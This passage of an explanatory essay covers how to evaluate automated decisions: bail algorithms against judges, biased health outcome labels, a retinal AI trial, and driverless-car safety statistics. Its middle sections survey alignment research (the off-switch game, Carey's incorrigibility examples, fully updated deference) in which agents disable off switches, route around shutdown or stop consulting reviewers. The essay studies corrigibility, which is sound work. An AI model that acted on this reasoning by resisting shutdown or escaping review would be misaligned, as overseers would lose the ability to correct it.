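To separate the two explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues used a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants lenient judges released and compares whom stricter judges and an algorithm would jail next. The judge a defendant faced depended largely on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges heard similar cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer missed appearances. If the stricter judges had just set a lower bar for jail, the extra people they jailed should have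 been the riskiest of those the lenient judges released. Only a third of them came from the riskiest 12% of defendants, although that group was large enough to include them all. The algorithm could have achieved the same 9.9% reduction by jailing 2.8 points more than the lenient judges did, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more.

In a larger simulation, the algorithm made every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed. In the final version of the study, the algorithm could cut missed appearances by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9% without more missed appearances. These figures rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records.

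Judges may have known things that weren't in the records. The researchers give a hypothetical example in which judges can see gang tattoos, which predict trouble, and never release anyone who has one. Using released defendants to predict how jailed ones would have behaved would then make the jailed ones look safer than they were. To test how much this could matter, the researchers made the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The algorithm still kept 58% of its reduction in missed appearances and 44% of its reduction in jailing, leaving reductions of roughly 14% and 19%.

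There is also direct evidence that judges did not use their extra information well. The researchers built a second model that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. Releasing defendants in the order of this model's predictions gave better results than the judges did, much as Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they copied. On average, the judges' departures from their usual pattern made their decisions worse.

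With the same number of people in jail, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have cut rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. This addresses the objection that judges may have been pursuing goals the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court. Black and Hispanic people would have made up about the same share of those in jail, at 90.1% compared with 88.9% under the judges' decisions. Other versions of the algorithm lowered that share while keeping gains on other outcomes.

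These checks cover only the goals that someone recorded. If a judge released a mother because her children had nobody else to care for them, and the mother then missed a hearing, the judge's decision would count as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law leaves little room for such reasons, and they warn against treating sentencing the same way. A sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending are not enough to show that an algorithm would sentence better than a judge.

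Other work on New York supports a more cautious version of the finding. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Since 20% is a minimum, most judges may do worse than the algorithm, but the estimate doesn't show that they do.

### Judges who override an algorithm

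The New York simulation assumed that the algorithm's choices would take effect. Courts that use such tools usually let judges overrule them, in the hope that judges will catch the errors.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses outcomes to evaluate pretrial release decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation before they decide. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have jailed. The paper measures failure by misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed court or was arrested again before the case ended.

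A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, which reflects her values rather than her skill. So the researchers compared the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. That calculation again needs outcomes for people whom judges jailed. But some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how that whole group would behave. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against her release rate, then extended the line to where a judge would release everybody.

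The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than releasing defendants at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released. If they had allowed for every possibility, from all of them behaving well to all behaving badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But they got similar results when they extrapolated to jailed defendants in other ways, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

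They calculate that if the city released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%. But total misconduct would rise, from about 13.2 cases per 100 people arrested to 14.7, because judges had released only 83% of defendants.

The judges who did well overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court can't identify them by counting overrides. The better judges seem to have used different information. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

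Judges' past performance partly predicted their later performance, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves of their cases. But the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones, so the court could not safely reserve the power to override for the best tenth. Judges in this city also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer who questions the person or investigates the claim is more likely to learn something the algorithm doesn't take into account.

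### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Outcomes can themselves be biased. US health systems use algorithms to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted each patient's health care costs, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

Black patients had less access to care, so a given illness led to less spending on them. At the same risk score, they were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the scores against spending would not have revealed the fault, because the algorithm could predict spending accurately and still pass over people who needed help. The researchers found it by comparing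 the scores with patients' actual health.

A second measure is often the only way to find such a bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that a difference between groups in the recorded outcomes may be real or may come from how people recorded them, and that the records alone aren't enough to tell which. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that anyone who publishes a dataset state who chose the labels, how the labels were produced, and where one measure is a proxy for another, as cost was for need.

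Rearrest has a similar weakness as a measure of crime, because the police can only arrest people they notice. Counting complaints at the refund desk can also miss mistakes. If customers who write in a second language complain less when the shop wrongly refuses them, a system that refuses them too often will seem to make few mistakes.

Even an accurately measured outcome is weak evidence about a single decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the result also depends on luck. If a lender approves someone with a 2% chance of default and loses the money, the approval was not a mistake, and refusing the loan probably would have been. Outcomes can be used to judge a decision-maker only over many cases, and only if the measure counts the losses people care about.

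### A diagnostic tested against a reading centre

Testers can avoid selective labels when they can find the right answer for every case, regardless of the system's output. They did this in the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff photograph the back of the patient's eye, and the system decides whether the patient has more than mild disease. No doctor reviews the photographs first.

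*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports on 900 people with diabetes who were enrolled at primary care clinics and had no history of diabetic retinopathy. The reference standard came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Photographers certified by the centre took wider, three-dimensional images of the eye and cross-sectional scans of the retina, and its graders applied an established severity scale. The graders therefore had better information than the system. The researchers set the system's pass marks in advance.

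| | Result | Plausible range | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the system flagged | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the system cleared | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Share of patients for whom the system could give a result | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | |

The reading centre found the disease in 198 people, about 24% of those it assessed. If 1,000 similar patients came to a clinic and the system could read all their images, it would detect about 208 of the 238 with the disease and miss 30. It would also send about 71 patients without the disease to a specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis on its own.

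In a later test on Dutch patients, the system's measured sensitivity depended heavily on the grading criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that three retinal specialists graded images from people with type 2 diabetes under two sets of criteria. The system's answers were the same in both cases, but its sensitivity was 91% under one set and 68% under the other, with specificity at 84% and 86%. A buyer who saw only the first result would expect the system to miss far fewer patients than a buyer who saw only the second.

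*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the manufacturer reports using the system in over 1,000 clinics and accepts legal liability for its results. The number of clinics shows how widely the system is used, but not how accurate it is. The paper describes the system's role as deciding who should see a specialist, not giving a final diagnosis. The problem of selective labels therefore returns in ordinary use, because specialists examine the patients the system refers and soon find the false alarms, but nobody examines the patients it clears. To keep measuring what the system misses, a clinic would have to send some of the cleared patients for a full examination too.

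*Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, a 2025 review, lists only one other system, EyeArt, with FDA approval to screen for the disease without human evaluation. EyeArt has a reported sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 88%. The two companies ran separate trials, so the figures do not show which system is better.

### Decisions that no outcome will settle

Some decisions never produce an outcome that shows who was right. Medical schools can follow the students they admit, but *Artificial or intelligent?* notes that people do not agree on what makes a good doctor. Researchers call this the criterion problem. They often fall back on supervisors' ratings, which makes human judgment the standard again.

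In other cases, the outcome exists in principle, but the decision prevents anyone from seeing it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose treatment makes it impossible to learn whether they could have recovered. It scores a model against actual outcomes where these are certain, and against experts' judgments of what would have happened where they are not. Reporting the two results separately shows a hospital how much of the model's apparent accuracy depends on the experts' opinions.

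The refund desk has decisions like this too. Suppose a customer reports a cracked blender three days late because she was in hospital. The courier's record proves that she missed the deadline, but it doesn't settle whether the shop should refund her anyway. The shop could ask five people to decide 100 such requests, each working alone and without seeing the system's answer. They might be unanimous on 60 and split three to two on 15. If the system disagrees with a unanimous panel, it has probably made a mistake, but if it disagrees with a three-to-two majority, two of the panel still chose the same answer, and a different five people might have agreed with it.

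The five may share a prejudice, as the assessors at St George's did, so the panel should include customers and other people from outside the refund desk. For matters of taste, the preferences of the people affected may be the only standard. If the system chooses pictures for the shop's website, the shop should ask its customers which they prefer, because no expert knows better than they do what they like.

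The panel should also give written reasons, since others can check a reason even when they can't check a verdict. The shop can find out whether the customer really was in hospital. It can also give another panel a less polite version of the same request, to see whether that panel accepts the excuse. If the reasons pass these checks, the shop can turn them into a rule, such as accepting requests up to a week late when illness caused the delay. It can then test the system against the rule on new requests, using the same kind of records it uses to settle ordinary refunds. When a request still divides the panel, the system should not fail for choosing either side, but it should fail if it pays customers who write fluently and refuses less fluent customers with the same excuse.

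## When an agent should defer to a fallible person

In the refund examples so far, the shop has decided when the system must ask a clerk. An agent could also judge for itself whether asking is worthwhile. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have studied when such an agent would let a person correct it. If it would do so whenever correction helped, the shop could let the agent decide when to ask.

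### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot aims to do as well as possible for her and has three choices. It can act at once without letting her intervene, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

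A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when its value, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with negative values counted as 0. Acting without asking is worth E[U], which includes the negative values, and stopping is worth 0. Asking is never worse than either, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

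Suppose the refund agent is deciding whether to send a customer a new blender before the courier reports on the broken one. There is a 90% chance that sending it is worth +10 to the shop and a 10% chance that it is worth −50.

| Agent's choice | Average result if the action is good (90%) | Average result if the action is bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
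| Ask a perfect reviewer | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask a reviewer who stops 10% of good and 10% of bad actions | +9 | −45 | 3.6 |

The perfect reviewer more than doubles the value of acting because she prevents all of the possible loss. With the weak reviewer in the last row, the agent does better to act without asking. She stops one in ten good actions and one in ten bad ones, so her refusals are no more informative than stopping actions at random.

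A clerk who stops 60% of bad actions and 10% of good ones is worth asking, because asking gives an expected value of 6.1. If the clerk still blocks 10% of good actions, the agent should ask whenever the clerk catches more than 18% of bad ones. This is the expected-cost rule with a free review, except that the agent now applies it, using its own estimates of the risk and of how accurate the clerk is.

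### How certainty weakens the reason to ask

When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can write the gain from asking, compared with the better of acting and stopping, as a formula:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs, which measures how unsure it is. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. If her decisions don't depend on U, this term is zero, and asking her only lowers the robot's expected payoff, by |μ|Pr(C). The weak reviewer at the refund desk causes this loss, which is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

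So the robot has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain, or as it judges the person less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car's task is clear and the child has poor judgment, offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

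Suppose the refund agent comes to believe that only 1% of its replacements are bad. Acting now seems to be worth 9.4, and asking the clerk who catches 60% of bad replacements seems to be worth 8.7, so the agent stops asking her. If the true figure is still 10%, the agent gets 4 from each action instead of the 6.1 it would get by asking. The clerk could still catch 60% of the bad replacements, but because the agent no longer asks her, she has no chance to show it that its estimate is wrong.

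To make an agent ask more often, a designer could make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this gave the robot a stronger reason to ask but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models often fail to match their uncertainty to the evidence.

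The person may also know less than the agent. Suppose the agent has a message from the courier that confirms a claim, while the clerk's screen shows only a suspicious date. The agent can predict that she will wrongly refuse the claim, so it does better for the shop by going ahead. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) for the general result that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. Showing the clerk the courier's message would solve the problem here, but it is harder to solve when the agent's evidence is too long or technical for her to assess.

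### Gains and losses from disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a series of orders instead of answering a single question. One robot follows every order. Another estimates her preferences from the orders and does whatever is best by that estimate. The second robot's "autonomy advantage" is the average value of its actions minus the average value of following her orders.

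Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has the right model of a person and makes the best use of her orders, it will do at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It can always follow an order, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It gains nothing from autonomy unless it sometimes disobeys, and it should obey every order only if the person never makes mistakes. When the person is less reliable, the robot eventually gains more from autonomy but takes longer to learn what she wants.

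These gains come from removing noise, as they did for Goldberg's formulas. The simulated person makes random slips, and serious slips are rarer than minor ones. Suppose a clerk is right 80% of the time about refunds for opened headphones, her mistakes are random, and the agent starts with no view of its own. She approves nine such requests and refuses a tenth. This pattern is 65,536 times as likely if the shop should refund opened headphones as if it should not. The agent therefore treats the refusal as a slip and pays the tenth refund.

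But the tenth customer may already have got her money back from her bank. If the agent's model leaves out bank refunds, it will confidently overrule a correct refusal. When Milli and colleagues removed features that mattered to the person from a robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still gained from its autonomy. The researchers recommend that designers err on the side of including too many features.

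They also propose a way to test whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks, for each order separately, whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. If many orders fail this check, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test would not catch the headphones error, though, because an agent that thinks the clerk may dislike refunding headphones can explain each refusal on its own.

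Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should lean towards obedience for now. That advice gives the clerk more authority than the theorem does, because the theorem assumes a correct model of what she cares about.

### Faults the agent does not know about

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general theory behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve a person whose goal it has to infer. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the robot's own goal contains a programming error. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The person knows which case it is and can tell the robot what to do.

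There is a 10% chance that the robot's goal has a plus sign where it should have a minus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever the person says. In 5% of all games the robot is faulty and the action is really worth −50, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2, so on average she loses by playing, whatever orders she gives.

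An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot is still unsure which of two kinds of case it faces, but neither gives it a reason to stop, because it is considering the wrong set of possibilities.

Carey then has the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and then order a shutdown. A working robot earns 1, and a faulty one that ignores the first order stops before it does harm, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the loss returns.

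Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates its own problems. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and produces nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have earned by carrying on, small differences decide what it does. It leaves the switch alone if disabling it takes slightly more effort than accepting shutdown, and disables it if its parts have some other small use.

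The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues can also fail. In another of Carey's examples, the robot's model treats a better action and a worse one as the same. At the refund desk, the agent might record both cash refunds and store credit as "compensate the customer". It would predict the clerk's choices perfectly during the trial, then give store credit to everyone who should have had cash.

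Carey assumed the 10% for the example, so the calculation doesn't show how often real agents would have such faults. But people most need an off switch when something in the agent is wrong, and the reassuring theorems cover only agents whose relevant parts are right. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The agent must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

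### An agent with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U, the value of its action to the person, only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch and learn from those sources before deciding whether to act.

In the blender example, if the agent could learn from the shop's records which replacements are good, it would earn 9 without asking anyone. That is as much as it would earn with a perfect reviewer, and more than the 6.1 it earns with the ordinary clerk. If the clerk is likely to switch it off before it finishes reading the records, it has a reason to stop her from doing so.

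An essay on *updated deference* argues that once an agent has learned all it can about its goal, it will see no further value in correction. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that can foresee reaching that point may resist shutdown earlier, so that it survives to use what it learns.

This would be harmless if the agent ended up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that assumes people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns that they like red, it can't learn anything it considers relevant from being shut down.

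The essay on *updated deference* explains why it is difficult for a designer to make the agent believe that it can never finish learning. The agent defers because it thinks people's actions reflect the right goal. If they do, it can learn the goal by watching people, and if they don't, it has no reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten also records an exchange between Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objects that the paperclip AI would exist only if its designer gave every other human goal a probability of zero. He argues that an agent with a broad enough set of possible goals would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. Even if the set left out the exact human goal, he says, an agent that came within 0.1% of it would probably serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

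Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops investigating when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes that any rule we can state today for learning human values would lead to a goal far from the true one. Even an agent built with a perfect rule would not let people correct it, though they would never need to.

The disagreement is about whether the agent's model of what people want can be wrong in a way that no evidence will fix. Russell's condition requires the designers to include the right goal, or something very close to it, in the set of possible goals. Carey's sign error shows how they could fail to do this without noticing. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule anyone can state is much stronger, and he does not prove it in the exchange. A refund agent with no access to its own off switch is less dangerous than the agents Russell and Yudkowsky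 have in mind. But if it gradually stops asking the clerk questions, the shop still can't tell whether the agent has learned what the shop wants or has just ruled out the alternatives in its model.

### What choices cannot reveal

Russell's hope and the robots of Milli and colleagues both depend on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is never enough to identify those preferences. It describes a person by a goal and a "planner", which turns that goal into choices and includes her biases and mistakes, but an observer sees only the choices.

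Suppose a clerk pays valid claims written in fluent English and refuses equally valid claims written in poor English. At least three explanations fit her behavior.

| Explanation | What an agent serving her goal would do |
|---|---|
| She wants to pay all valid claims but misjudges those in poor English | Pay both kinds |
| She wants to pay only fluent customers and makes no mistakes | Pay only fluent customers |
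| She wants to pay only customers who write poorly, and always does the opposite of what she wants | Pay only customers who write poorly |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices in every future case. The proof is that, for any goal, one can imagine a planner that ignores the goal and makes exactly the choices the person makes.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring simpler explanations does not help. An explanation in which the person wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly, is among the shortest. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last row of the table, adds almost nothing to the program's length.

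A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe many particular biases, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest.

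Asking the clerk what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are behaviour too, and the agent must assume she usually means what she says. People make assumptions like this about one another all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest that designers try to find a small set that would let an agent learn the rest from data.

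### Assumptions that make learning possible

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested some assumptions of this kind. It describes a student who allows a month for a paper she expects to take two weeks, then misses the deadline. An observer who assumes she plans well, apart from random slips, can't tell whether she wanted to finish earlier or later than she did, but one who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can infer she wanted to finish on time.

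Shah and colleagues wanted an AI to learn such biases from data, so that programmers would not have to list them. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either her choices are close to the best possible or the AI knows her goal in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated people with faults such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, who moved around a grid towards rewards.

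The results were mixed. Learning how a person plans could reveal her goals better than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network that imitated her planning was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

The shop could use the version with known goals. For late requests, the courier's record shows which refunds the clerk should have paid, so comparing her decisions with it shows that she misreads dates. The agent can then correct for this in similar cases where the record is missing. It can't assume that she makes the same kind of mistake when she judges a customer's excuse for being late, because people often have different biases in different tasks.

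A person's mistakes can reveal her preferences to an observer who knows her bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so her choice doesn't show which reward she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

Perfectly rational behaviour can also leave an observer unsure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when every best action for one goal is also a best action for another, seeing such an action can raise an assistant's confidence in the first goal only up to a limit. Suppose a clerk who cares only about valid claims would always give a refund for a particular claim, while a clerk who cares about keeping customers happy would be equally content to give a refund or a replacement. If the agent starts out thinking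 the two goals equally likely and then sees a refund, its confidence that the clerk cares only about valid claims rises to two-thirds. The clerk could tell it more by choosing cases where the two goals call for different actions, or by explaining her decision.

All these methods rely on something the agent did not learn from the choices. If a designer supplies the wrong assumption about human error, more data will make the agent more confident without making it right.

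### Who decides that the agent may stop asking

If deference comes from uncertainty, as in the work of Russell, Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues, the agent decides when to defer. It asks only as long as asking seems worthwhile. People influence this mainly in advance, through the beliefs and the model of human error they give it. Later objections count only as far as the agent treats them as evidence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the off-switch result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person is irrational. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve a human's goal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this kind of uncertainty part of a mandate that also limits what the agent may observe and do.

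Other researchers want deference to be a fixed requirement. They call an agent "corrigible" if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition by Soares and colleagues quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Carey's shutdown module takes this approach, as does *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which gives the agent a small set of fixed values that include keeping its off switch working. The values are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to make an agent with any goal accept changes to that goal. In all these designs, people outside the agent decide when it may stop asking, however confident the agent is.

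A fixed requirement to ask sometimes makes the agent wait for a person whose answer is useless. In the blender example, asking loses 0.4 per action if the agent is right that the clerk stops good and bad actions equally often, but gains 2.1 if the agent is wrong and she catches 60% of bad actions. The shop should therefore require the agent to ask if there is more than a 16% chance that the agent is wrong about her. *The Oversight Game* studies when to use reviewers' limited time if they are too busy to answer every question, without requiring the agent to be unsure of its goal.

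In *Abstract approval-direction*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a third approach, in which the agent picks the action that its human operator would consider good "upon reflection". Asking the operator is one of the actions she could approve of, so the agent may stop asking when it predicts that, after thinking it over, she would not want to be asked. This approach still requires the agent to predict her judgment correctly.

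Her ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. If she rated the best action 1 and every other action 0, sending the blender at once would have an expected rating of 0.9, and the agent would send it despite the 10% chance of losing 50. The approach also limits the agent to actions whose merits she can recognise. But Christiano expects its failures to be milder. An agent that predicts the ratings of an inattentive operator would probably do careless work, but it would have no goal of its own to defend against her.

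An agent could also imitate the clerk, asking a question whenever she would have asked a colleague. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because the agent can copy her choices without separating her goals from her mistakes. For the same reason, it also copies her biases. Choosing actions she would approve of could in principle work better, since after thinking at length she may reject a decision she made in a hurry. But the shop's records contain only her quick clicks.

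The shop can combine these approaches. It can list actions that always need approval and let the agent ask about others based on its uncertainty or its predictions of the clerk's wishes, but never let it skip a required question. If the agent reports that it no longer needs to ask about some kind of refund, the shop can check those refunds against the courier's records. It should change the list only if the records support the agent, because the agent's confidence comes from the same model that may be wrong.

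## What a supervised track record says about unsupervised action

Suppose the refund system has proposed payments for several months, and a clerk has checked every one and found no serious errors. The system may still make serious errors, but too rarely for one to have appeared yet.

If each case is independent and the system errs with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so n cases without an error rule out higher error rates with 95% confidence.

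| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Doctors review 250 cases in Utah's prescription pilot. Even if they find no serious errors, that record can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of three serious errors in every 250 cases, though the true rate may be much lower. A single serious error in a record of n cases raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

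Whether a bound is low enough depends on what an error costs. By the earlier expected-cost rule, a clerk who catches 60% of errors is worth her cost on a $500 refund if the system is wrong more than 0.7% of the time. About 430 clean cases would show that it is wrong less often than that. For an action that could lose $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.007%, and the shop would need about 43,000 clean cases, which would take more than a century to collect at one a day.

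The shop also has to decide in advance which cases count. A system that errs 1% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a mistake. If the shop tries twelve versions with that error rate and promotes the first with a clean run, it has about a 64% chance of promoting one.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driverless cars show how hard it is to measure rare harms. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

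Measuring more common harms takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same comparison. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

Waymo grew out of a Google project whose test cars had, at one point, driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, a 95% reduction. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Even allowing for luck in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

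The evidence on deaths is still weak. At least one person has died in those 271.3 million miles. The Arizona Daily Star's article *Data* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another driver. This death belongs in the comparison because the human average also counts deaths regardless of fault. One death puts the upper bound at about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths, it would have been 1.1, about the same as the human average. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

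Waymo produced these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked them independently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and finds 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

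The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limitations of the study. The cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

These are good results for ordinary city driving, but Waymo collected almost all of the evidence after it removed the human driver from the car. It could not have collected this evidence earlier, because a person in the car could prevent a crash by taking the wheel.

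### Errors the reviewer stopped and errors she missed

A supervised record measures the system and its reviewer together. If a shop counts only the wrong refunds that customers received, it leaves out the ones its clerk stopped. If the clerk catches 60% of the system's errors, the other 40% reach customers. A record of 3,000 refunds with no wrong payment therefore puts the upper bound on the system's own error rate at 0.25%, not the 0.1% that applies to the system and clerk together.

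The shop might instead count how often the clerk corrects the system, but that count leaves out the errors she misses. If she catches 15% of errors and corrects three requests in a thousand, the system is probably wrong on 20 of them. If she corrects none of 250, the upper bound on the system's error rate is 3/(250 × 0.15), or 8%. If she caught every error, the same 250 cases would give a bound of 1.2%.

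The shop can avoid the problem by recording the system's proposal before the clerk sees it and checking a random sample of proposals against the courier's records. According to Kalra and Paddock, after a test driver takes control of a driverless car, its developers similarly work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Their answer is less certain than the courier's records because it depends on a model of what everyone else on the road would have done.

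### Why 3,000 similar cases count for fewer

The 3/n bound holds only if the cases are independent. Suppose the shop's 3,000 clean requests involve 30 couriers, each with its own date format, and the system reads any given format either always correctly or always wrongly. The shop has then tested 30 formats about 100 times each, so n is 30, and the chance that the system will misread a new courier's dates could still be as high as about 10%.

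Usually the cases in a group are only partly alike. If each group has m cases and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the number of independent cases is:

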